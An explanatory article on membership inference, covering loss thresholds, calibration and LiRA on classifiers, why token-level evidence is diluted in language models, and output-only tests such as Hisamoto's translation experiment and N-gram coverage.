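# Membership inference on sequence generation models

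## What membership inference is and how it works on classifiers

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether an example was in the training data of a machine learning model, called the target model. Examples in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. An attack is any procedure that scores how likely an example is to be a member, even when an auditor working for the model's owner runs it.

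Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace membership inference to genetics in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, citing Homer and colleagues, who showed in 2008 that they could detect one individual's presence in a complex mixture of DNA. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought it to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, warning that anyone who can show that a patient's record helped train a model for some disease may have learned that the patient has the disease. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) note in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* that the US standards agency NIST and the British data protection regulator ICO both regard such attacks as a possible breach of confidentiality.

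Privacy auditors are still the main users of membership inference, but rights holders now use it to check whether a developer trained on their books. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* mentions an audit of this kind aimed at OpenAI. Benchmark organisers use it to check whether their test questions leaked into a model's training data, because a score is meaningless if the model has trained on the answers.

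### The membership game

Membership inference can be defined precisely as a game. A challenger tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include an example in the training set, trains the model, and gives a tester the example and some access to the model. The tester then has to say whether the example was included, which random guessing gets right half the time.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, use a slightly different order, in which the challenger trains the model first and then flips a coin to decide whether the tester gets an example from the training set or a new one from the same source. They score the tester by "advantage", the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. An advantage of zero is no better than guessing, and an advantage of one means the tester is always right.

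The members and non-members are drawn from the same source so that any advantage the tester has must come from the model. If all the members dated from 2019 and all the non-members from 2024, the tester could tell them apart by date without using the model.

### Why the loss on one label is evidence

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Its loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights to lower the loss on batches of training examples. These changes lower the loss on other examples only to the extent that they capture general patterns, so training examples (members) tend to end up with lower losses than other examples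 (non-members).

A classifier's average loss can be much lower on its training data than on new data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on new ones, 71 times as high. The gap looks much smaller when measured by accuracy, which was 99.94% on training images and 93.63% on new ones.

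Yeom and colleagues proposed a very simple attack. The tester queries the model once, computes the loss, and calls the example a member if the loss is below a threshold, such as the model's average training loss. They also proved that if the tester instead answers "non-member" with probability proportional to the loss, the tester's advantage equals the amount by which the average loss on fresh examples exceeds the average loss on training examples, divided by the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, this advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy.

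Overfitting (doing better on the training data than on fresh data) is enough to make membership inference work, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure designed to make a model leak membership to anyone holding a secret key, while performing almost normally on everything else.

Shokri and colleagues had earlier used a more laborious method that relies on reference models, which they called shadow models. The tester trains several shadow models on data resembling the target's training data, and so knows which examples each one trained on. The tester then trains a second classifier to tell members from non-members using the shadow models' outputs, and applies it to the target model's output. Against models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, the method's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's.

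Those figures are dated, and some of the target models in that paper were badly overfitted. The network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, labelled only about 20% of its test images correctly. Much of the evidence of membership was also in the loss alone. When Yeom and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, 69% of the examples flagged using the loss were members, against 72–74% of those flagged using shadow models. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 87% against over 99%.

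### Easy non-members and hard members

The loss threshold is good at identifying non-members but close to useless at identifying members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the tester should be most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members.

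The trouble is that some images are easy for any model. A clear photograph of a ship gets a tiny loss whether or not it was in the training set, while an odd photograph may keep a fairly high loss even after training on it. Calibration is the correction for this. Watson and colleagues take the example's score under the target model and subtract its average score under reference models that did not train on it:

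calibrated score = score under target − average score under reference models

Here the score is minus the loss, so a higher score means the example is more likely a member. If the target model and the reference models all give the ship a probability of 0.99, its calibrated score is zero. If the target model gives the odd photograph 0.60 and the reference models give it 0.20, its calibrated score is log(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1. The loss alone would have ranked the ship as the more likely member. With a single reference model, Watson and colleagues raised the AUC (defined below) of the loss attack from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.911 to 0.903.

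### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Subtracting an average corrects for how hard an example is, but it ignores how much the example's score varies from one model to another, and how far training on the example usually moves it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses all of this. It works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that about half of them include the example and half do not. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256.
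2. For each reference model, take the probability *p* of the correct label and convert it to *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from the models that trained on the example ("in") and another to the scores from the models that did not ("out").
4. Compute the same score *s* under the target model, and take the ratio of the two densities at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

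A ratio above one favours membership. Step 2 converts the probability to *s* because raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and losses are skewed, whereas *s* is roughly normal, so the tester has to estimate only four numbers per example.

Suppose the "in" scores have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, the "out" scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the target model gives 5.5 (a probability of about 0.996). The likelihood ratio is then about 3.9, partly because the "in" distribution is narrower. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrowing variance contraction and treats it as evidence separate from the shift in the mean.

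LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate detects more true cases than a threshold on that ratio. This guarantee holds only if the densities are correct, and LiRA's densities only approximate the distribution of a single score.

An "offline" version needs less computation and suits testers who can't train new models for each example. It fits only the "out" distribution and measures how surprising the target model's score would be if the example were a non-member.

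### What an average can hide

Studies of membership inference often report two measures of success. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of members the tester finds when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a chosen share of non-members, such as 0.1%.

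Two attacks, each tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, can both have an AUC of 0.505, which most readers would dismiss as noise. Attack A identifies 100 of the members with certainty and scores everyone else at random. Attack B raises the score of every member by the same tiny amount. At a threshold that allows an FPR of 0.1%, or 10 false positives, Attack A finds about 110 members. Attack B finds about 11, so a record it flags is only slightly more likely to be a member than a non-member.

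Carlini and colleagues argued from a case like this that testers should report the TPR at very low FPRs, because privacy should not be judged by the average case. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, LiRA guessed right 63.8% of the time and the loss threshold 59.4%, but at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the loss threshold found essentially none. Ranking attacks by AUC can even reverse their order by TPR at a low FPR. In Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline test on CIFAR-10, the loss threshold had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56), but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0.1% of members, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

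Newer attacks find more members at low FPRs. Niu and colleagues compare an example's likelihood ratio with the ratios of many randomly chosen non-members and combine the comparisons into one score. On CIFAR-100, at an FPR of 0.01%, their attack found 16.8% of members, compared with 11.6% for LiRA. Its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.921 compared with 0.915.

A low FPR still isn't the same as a trustworthy flag, because members may be rare among the examples a tester checks. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula for precision, the share of flagged examples that really are members, in which π is the share of members among everything tested:

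precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

LiRA identifies 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. At those rates, its precision is about 99% if half the examples are members, 90% if one in ten is, and 46% if one in a hundred is. A stricter threshold helps if the tester can set it accurately, which Jebreel and Sánchez doubt. When they set thresholds from reference models alone, aiming for an FPR of 0.001% on well-regularised CIFAR-10 classifiers, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models.

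They also found that ordinary good training practice removes most of the signal. The table shows LiRA's results on CIFAR-10 when the target model is trained in three different ways. "Regularised" adds more image augmentation, dropout and weight decay, all standard ways to reduce overfitting. "Pretrained" also starts from a model already trained on a larger image collection.

| Training of the target | Test accuracy | Fresh loss ÷ training loss | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
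|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.66 | 2.7% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.5% |

Accuracy went up as the leak shrank, so a developer has good reason to train this way even if privacy is not a concern. Membership inference works well on classifiers when their training loss is far below their loss on fresh data.

### From one label to a sequence

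A classifier makes one prediction per example. An autoregressive model makes many. It predicts each token (a word, part of a word, or a piece of an image) from the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the loss of a sequence is the sum of its per-token losses. If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.8, the losses are 0.11, 0.69, 3.00 and 0.22. The total is 4.02, and about three quarters of it comes from the third token.

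The classifier methods apply directly to sequence models if the tester replaces the loss on the label with the total or average loss over the sequence. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, call this the naive application of LiRA and instead fit the ratio to the whole list of per-token losses. Calibration also works for sequences. The tester subtracts the sequence's log-probability under a reference model from its log-probability under the target model.

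### What the tester can see

All of this assumes that the tester can read off probabilities, and often that isn't so. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, sort attacks into black-box (queries only), grey-box (queries plus some knowledge of the training data) and white-box (full access), and complain that some work labelled black-box is really grey-box. For sequence models it helps to divide access by what comes out of the model:

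- Text only. The tester supplies a prompt and reads the reply, and cannot compute a loss directly.
- A ranked list of words. At each position the tester can look up the place of the correct token among the candidates, without knowing how probable any of them is.
- Token probabilities. The tester can compute every per-token loss, and so run the loss threshold, calibration and LiRA.
- The weights. The tester can also inspect gradients and internal activations, or train the model further. Watson and colleagues use this last option to get a cheap reference model: they continue training the target on other data until it loses some of its fit to the original examples.

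Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier findings that, for classifiers, an example's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership, and that white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, bring marginal gains at best.

The tester's resources matter at least as much as access. Training reference models takes computing power and data that resembles the target's training data but mostly doesn't overlap with it. Wu and Cao consider such data hard to get in practice. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR classifier in six minutes, so training 256 of them takes about a day on one machine, but few testers could afford to train 256 large language models.

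## How token-by-token prediction hides the evidence

Attacks that work on classifiers mostly fail on large language models, for several separate reasons. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five of these attacks against Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split. No attack reached an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code.

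### Too many possible outputs

A classifier with 100 classes can return all 100 probabilities, and the original shadow-model attack was trained on that whole list. A translation model can't return a probability for every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10<sup>90</sup> outputs of 20 tokens. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) point out that such a model can at most return a score for the one translation it produced, and that this score isn't normalised. They also wondered whether a chain of dependent predictions might itself obscure the leak of membership information.

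A tester who can get token probabilities has more evidence than one who can't. At each position, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. But these probabilities cover only the alternatives at each step of one sequence, out of an enormous number of possible sequences. For a known text of 200 tokens, the tester gets 200 losses and has to decide how to combine them.

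### Few tokens carry a trace of training

Most of those 200 losses are nearly useless. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* gives the example of a passage about Harry Potter. If the passage has already used the full name, almost any model will predict "Potter" after "Harry", so a low loss there is not evidence of membership. If "Harry" is the only word so far, a low loss on "Potter" is better evidence, because the context helps so little. (The example is a bit generous, since any model trained on the web has a good chance of guessing "Potter" anyway.)

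The research behind Brave's article, *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024), shows the same effect in a plot of the average loss at each position. Over the first 100 tokens, members had visibly lower losses than non-members. Over the last 100, both groups had low losses and the curves largely overlapped.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) with three passes over 10,000 synthetic educational texts. They then measured how far the loss on each token had fallen, both in those texts (members) and in 10,000 others from the same source (non-members). The loss fell by an average of 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so more than four fifths of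 the improvement had nothing to do with membership. The loss on the great majority of tokens hardly changed.

During fine-tuning, the change in loss was more than three standard deviations from the mean for about 1.8% of members' tokens, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution. The largest falls were about as common in non-members, so they don't show that the model memorised a particular text. Chen and colleagues attribute them to specialist terms that recur throughout the dataset, which the model learns whether or not it trains on a given text. Members and non-members differed most clearly in the tokens whose loss rose, where the rise was slightly smaller for members.

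They describe the fall in loss at position *j* as a sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{1}[\text{member}]\cdot\delta_j + \xi_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here δ is the effect of membership, which is zero at most positions, ξ is the rare but very large effect of specialist terms, and ε is ordinary noise. Averaging over the text therefore dilutes δ, and a single large ξ can outweigh it. Frequent words add to the problem because they make up much of any average. There is also no obvious passage to focus on, because the extreme tokens were scattered almost at random through each text.

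### Texts differ more than members do

As the previous section described, an easy photograph can get a low loss without being a member, and this problem is worse with text. A repetitive text can get a very low loss without being in the training data. Chang and colleagues also show a training text whose loss jumps where it switches from English to Bulgarian.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used sentences from the middle of six well-known novels and an index that counts exactly how often each sentence occurs in the training data of OLMo 2, another open model family. Under the smallest OLMo 2 model, the sentences that occurred in the data had a median loss of 4.23 per token, while thirteen sentences from the same books that never occurred word for word had a median of 3.64. By loss alone, these non-members looked more like members than the members did, though thirteen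 sentences is a small sample.

Nik Khah also replaced one word in each of 92 member sentences with a near-synonym, and checked that the new sentence was not in the training data. The median loss rose by about 0.4 per token. The increase was the same, within noise, whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. So although it looks like a strong sign of membership, it mostly reflects that the original writer chose a better word.

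Calibration is meant to correct for this, but Duan and colleagues note that suitable reference models are scarce for web text because everyone collects data from the same web. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly, and so did a combination of all of them. The best one gave the strongest attack overall, but its AUCs were still below 0.6.

### Why more tokens bring little more evidence

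A long text may not make up for weak evidence at each token, because the noise at different tokens is correlated and so does not fully average out. Neighbouring tokens share their context, and a model that handles a topic or style well will tend to have lower losses throughout the text.

Rossi and colleagues point out that using only the total loss means treating the token losses as independent. To test this assumption, they fine-tuned 484 copies of a Pythia model and measured how the losses at 128 positions varied together across the copies. Estimates that ignored the correlations stayed far from the measured pattern, no matter how many models they used.

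A small calculation shows how much correlation can matter. If each of *T* token losses has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\ell}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\bigl(1 + (T-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Membership lowers the loss by 0.5 at ten of them and does nothing at the other 190. The noise at each token has a standard deviation of 2. **These numbers are invented for illustration.**

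A member's average loss is then lower by 10 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.025. If tokens are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√200, or 0.14, so members and non-members are 0.18 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a separation of *d* standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the AUC here is about 0.55. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.47 and the AUC falls to about 0.52.

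The table compares this with a tester who somehow knows which ten tokens matter and averages only those.

| Tokens averaged | Correlation between tokens | Separation (standard deviations) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1.6% |
| All 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.2% |
| The right 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 6.2% |
| The right 10 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 4.7% |

Choosing the right tokens helps far more than anything else in this example. It also makes correlation less harmful, because ten tokens form fewer pairs that add to the variance.

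A longer text barely helps if the noise is correlated. Going from 200 to 2,000 tokens, with one in twenty still carrying the shift, raises the AUC of the plain average from 0.55 to 0.65 if the tokens are independent. With a correlation of 0.05, the AUC stays at about 0.52. As *T* grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so averaging any number of tokens reduces the variance no more than averaging 1/ρ = 20 independent ones would, and the original 200 already reduce it as much as 18 independent ones.

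Differences in difficulty between texts have the same effect. If one text is harder than another throughout, all its losses are higher, which appears across texts as a positive correlation between token losses. In the example, a correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to shifting all the losses in each text by a shared offset that varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.45. That standard deviation is 18 times the average shift from membership.

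In practice, correlations vary from pair to pair, and a tester who knows them can do better by weighting the tokens than by taking a plain average.

### Scoring a known text and generating a new one

To score a known text, a tester gives the model the true beginning, records the probability it assigns to the true next token, adds that token to the beginning, and repeats. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the model gives a true token a low probability, the loss for that token is high, but the next prediction still starts from the correct text.

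In free generation, each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose a training text contains "The committee approved the budget", but the model, given "The committee", produces "rejected". The rest of its sentence will be about a rejection and may share hardly any words with the training text, even if the model would have predicted the true continuation accurately when given "The committee approved".

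A model rarely reproduces a passage exactly, even one it predicts very well, because the passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.4, which is high for ordinary prose, the whole passage has a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. A tester who scores the passage sees a low average loss of 0.92 per token, but would almost certainly never obtain the passage by sampling from the model.

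Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this gap on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They took books from its training data and computed the probability the model gave each 50-token passage, given the 50 tokens before it. To find how probable a passage could be without memorisation, they did the same with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. After they removed quotations from older works, the highest probability in the newer books was between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>, depending on the book. They counted any passage above that level as memorised.

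By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. For the same chance, a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

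Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found the same gap in a much smaller model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. They calculated that even the easiest member would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to continue the text correctly for 50 tokens.

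A match can also be misleading, because models sometimes reproduce short pieces of text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and took the most likely token at each step. The output matched the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of members, but also for about 1.8% of passages from articles written after the model's training data ended. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long match is therefore good evidence of membership, but it is rare even among members.

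### When a non-member is nearly a member

Apart from near-copies, an image is normally either in a training set or not, but a text can be partly in one because people quote, copy and reuse phrases. Duan and colleagues found that the model they studied had trained on large parts of the non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member from Wikipedia also occurred somewhere in the training data, compared with 39.3% for scientific papers from arXiv and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

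Keeping only non-members that overlapped the training data by at most 20% raised the AUC of the plain loss attack from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.678 to 0.878 on GitHub. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a fair improvement, because the filter selects unusual texts and the attack may be detecting unusualness instead of non-membership. But the result does show that overlap can account for part of the difficulty.

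They also tried the reverse, replacing a single random token in a member. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged none of these altered members. This was correct under the strict definition of membership, which counts an altered copy as a non-member, but for someone worried about a leaked medical record, a copy with one wrong token is still a leak.

Developers usually decide whether a text counts as a member of the training data by checking for shared strings. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) cites thresholds of 50 shared characters for GPT-4 and eight shared tokens for Llama 3. It argues that a model can complete a text word for word even if the text counts as a non-member under such a rule. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of the supposed non-members in such work have near-duplicates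 in the training data. They would call a text a member if the training data contains anything within a chosen distance of it.

The reply seems right about what the model could have learned, but accepting it makes non-members harder to find. One of the newer books in their own study, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data. Similarly, when Nik Khah edited twelve famous lines to create non-members, two of the edited lines turned out to be variants that people had already written.

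### Is the evidence hidden or missing?

Two explanations for the weak results on language models are often treated as one. One is that the token losses contain the evidence, but the tests summarise it badly. The other is that there is very little evidence, because a large model trains on each text about once, among a vast number of others.

If the evidence in the invented example were missing rather than hidden, the shift at the ten tokens would be, say, 0.05 instead of 0.5. With independent noise, a tester who averages all 200 tokens would then get an AUC of about 0.505 instead of 0.55. Both are poor, and they are hard to tell apart in a small experiment. A tester who knows which ten tokens to use would get 0.71 if the evidence is hidden, but only 0.52 if it is missing.

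A useful experiment keeps the model and the texts fixed and changes only how the token losses are summarized. If a better summary identifies more members, the losses already contained evidence that the other summary missed. Rossi and colleagues did this with models that had made seven or ten passes over their training data. In most settings, a summary that used the individual token losses and their variation identified around ten times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.01% as the average loss did. The average loss therefore hides much of the evidence when models train on the same texts several times.

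The other experiment keeps the summary fixed and varies how often the model trains on each text. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters from scratch and attacked them with LiRA. After one pass over a dataset of the recommended size for each model, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. When two models processed the same number of tokens, the one trained once on all the data had an AUC of 0.620, and the one trained twice on half of it had an AUC of 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC of a larger model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

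This shows that a single pass leaves weaker evidence of membership, but that evidence may be stronger than those AUCs suggest, because LiRA used only one loss per text. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve, but this bound can't cover attacks that use the order or pattern of the token losses.

Nik Khah's study provides the strongest support for the claim that the evidence is missing. It compared the loss of the same sentence under an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, whose training data contained the sentence different numbers of times. Using the same sentence cancels most of the effect of its difficulty. If training leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies should have the lower loss. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was only −0.08 for models of about 7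 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, and the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation.

A separate test on loss alone did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. It did much better on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies (an AUC of 0.83, from only twelve lines), but it is hard to separate the effect of the copies from that of fame. The sentences were only 10 to 16 words long, and the study again used the average loss. The study provides good evidence that the average contains almost no evidence of membership at ordinary numbers of copies, and weaker evidence that the same is true of the full list of losses.

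Training may also leave a trace inside the model that hardly affects the loss. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the membership information that can be decoded from a model's internal activity and how the model uses that information in its output. Ordinary fine-tuning affected both. In one experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, contaminated training data changed the model's behaviour without a corresponding rise in the signals that loss-based attacks rely on.

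Finding out whether the evidence of membership in large models is missing or only hidden would require adding unique texts at random to a full training run, some once and others many times. The best available tests should detect the repeated texts, which would show that the tests work. If the same tests stayed at an AUC of 0.5 on the texts added once, the evidence would be missing for practical purposes, although a cleverer test might still find it. If they succeeded on those texts where the average loss failed, the evidence would be hidden. The experiment needs many texts to limit the effect of chance. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.004, which is small enough to tell 0.52 from 0.50. With 100 of each, it moves the AUC by about 0.04.

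Nik Khah also proposes adding texts in this way, and notes that it requires a whole training run. The answer may also depend on model size. Nik Khah compared the loss on sentences with the loss on their one-word edits, and found that the gap grew with the number of copies for the 13-billion-parameter model but not for the two smaller ones. That result is based on twelve famous lines, but today's largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters and may retain more from a single pass.

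## Testing membership from the output text alone

A tester who sees only a model's output text can't compute a loss. Hisamoto and colleagues studied this case in machine translation, where a commercial service usually returns only the translation. They described sequence generation as a chain of classifications, one per word, and tested whether the output still reveals membership.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

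In the experiment, Alice runs a translation service and keeps her training data secret. Bob has a German sentence and a human English translation of it, called the reference translation, and wants to know whether Alice trained on the pair. He can send her the German sentence once and read her translation. Carol, the referee, hands out the data and marks Bob's answers.

Carol took German–English sentence pairs from five collections, removed duplicates and shuffled them. She held back 5,000 pairs from each collection as non-members, gave the rest to Alice, and picked 5,000 of Alice's pairs from each collection as members. Bob therefore had to distinguish 25,000 members from 25,000 non-members when only random selection had separated the two groups.

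Alice trained on 10.1 million pairs. Bob got about 5.6 million of the same pairs to build reference models. His data included none of the members in the test and nothing from the largest collection, which stood in for a company's private data. This setup gave Bob an advantage, since a real tester might share much less data with the target.

Bob trained ten reference models in five pairs. Each model in a pair trained on a set of sentences that the other left out, so Bob could compare translations of the same sentences as members and as non-members. He then trained a classifier to tell members from non-members, using the translations from six of the models, and kept the other four for tuning and testing.

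### Comparing a translation with the reference

Bob's classifier used how closely the model's translation matched the reference. One measure of this is n-gram precision, the share of n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in the model's translation that also occur in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the model produces "The committee approved the budget on Monday". All seven of the model's words occur in the reference, along with five of its six two-word runs, three of its five three-word runs and one of its four four-word runs.

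BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, combines these four precisions and penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\min(0,\,1 - r/c)} \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

In the example this is 0.87 × 0.59, or about 0.52. BLEU for a single sentence also needs a small correction, called smoothing, because a sentence with no matching four-word run would otherwise score zero.

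Bob hoped that an unusually exact match would mean Alice's model had memorised the pair. He gave the four precisions and the smoothed BLEU score to five common types of classifier: a perceptron, a decision tree, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

None of them worked. Their accuracy on Alice's model was between 49.9% and 50.4%, and guessing gives 50%. With 50,000 sentences, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

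Bob then tried adding more information:

- The score that Alice's model gave its own translation. Accuracy was 49.7–50.4%.
- A quality estimate from a separate model that predicts how good a translation is. Accuracy was 49.8–50.4%. Members and non-members both had translations ranging from poor to good, so the estimate did not separate them.
- BERT, a pretrained language model, which compared the translation and the reference directly. Accuracy was 50.0%.

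For comparison, Hisamoto and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a translation contest might want an accuracy above 60% before checking an entry by hand.

### Unfamiliar sentences

Some sentences seemed much easier to classify. Carol also tested Bob on four kinds of text that Alice had not trained on: medical documents, the Koran, film subtitles and TED talks. The decision tree correctly classified 67% of the medical sentences and 94% of those from the Koran, and the neural network 74% and 98%. Accuracy was also high for sentences containing a word that never appeared in the reference model's training data, with the decision tree, naive Bayes and the neural network scoring between 68% and 89%.

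This is not a usable signal, because all of these sentences were non-members. A classifier that labels every poorly translated sentence a non-member will do well on them, and the perceptron scored 100% by labeling everything a non-member. A fair test would need Koran verses that Alice had trained on as well as verses she had not.

Bob also cannot tell which subjects or words are new to Alice's model. If he had a list of every word in her training data, he could rule out any sentence containing an unlisted word without querying the model.

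### What the failure shows

The classifiers failed on Bob's own models too. Even on the translations they had trained on, four of the five were right only 50.0–51.4% of the time. Nearest neighbours reached 61.6%, but only because each sentence's nearest neighbour was itself. The features therefore contained almost no information about membership, and a mismatch between Alice's model and Bob's doesn't explain the failure. There may have been a slight signal, since three classifiers scored 50.8–51.1% on reference models kept for testing, which is more than chance would explain on tens of thousands of sentences.

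One reason is that a sentence has many good translations and the service returns only one. Suppose training on a pair raises the probability of its reference translation from one in a million to one in a thousand. The loss falls by 6.9, a huge drop. But if the model gives some other translation a probability of one in a hundred, Alice may return it both before and after training on the pair, and Bob sees no change.

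The model's score doesn't fix this, because it is the score of the translation that Alice's model produced. Bob never learned what probability the model gave to the reference translation, which is the equivalent of a classifier's loss on the correct label.

The usual contrast with classifiers is therefore a bit unfair, because a tester who sees only a classifier's labels also loses most of the evidence, even though there is no chain of predictions. The CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier had a far lower loss on training images than on new ones, but its accuracy was only about six percentage points higher. A tester who saw only its labels and called every correctly labelled image a member would be right just 53% of the time.

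So the result fits the idea that dependent predictions obscure the leak, but weak features and a single output per sentence explain it just as well. Alice also ended training once her model stopped improving on fresh text, so there may have been little overfitting to detect. A better test would use the same model and sentences but let Bob see how Alice's model scored each word of the reference. Rank-based audits of translation models, described in the next section, come closer to this.

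Hisamoto and colleagues suggested that Bob might do better with several queries per sentence. They also had some success when they judged 500 sentences together.

### Sampling many continuations

Later methods for language models do use many queries. The simplest is N-Gram Coverage, from Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. It works as follows:

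1. Give the model the first half of the text and ask it to continue.
2. Sample 50 continuations (100 for passages from books), each no longer than the missing half.
3. For each continuation, compute its coverage, which is the share of words in the true second half that belong to a run of at least *L* words also found in the continuation.
4. Use the highest coverage among the samples as the membership score.

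Suppose the true ending is "rejected the plan after a long debate", the model writes "approved the plan after a short debate", and *L* is 3. The shared run "the plan after a" covers four of the seven words, so the coverage is 0.57. "Debate" also matches, but a single word is too short to count.

The method takes the highest score instead of the average because one close match among 50 samples is good evidence of membership, even if the other 49 look nothing like the text. More samples give more chances of a match, and the AUC rose with the number of samples.

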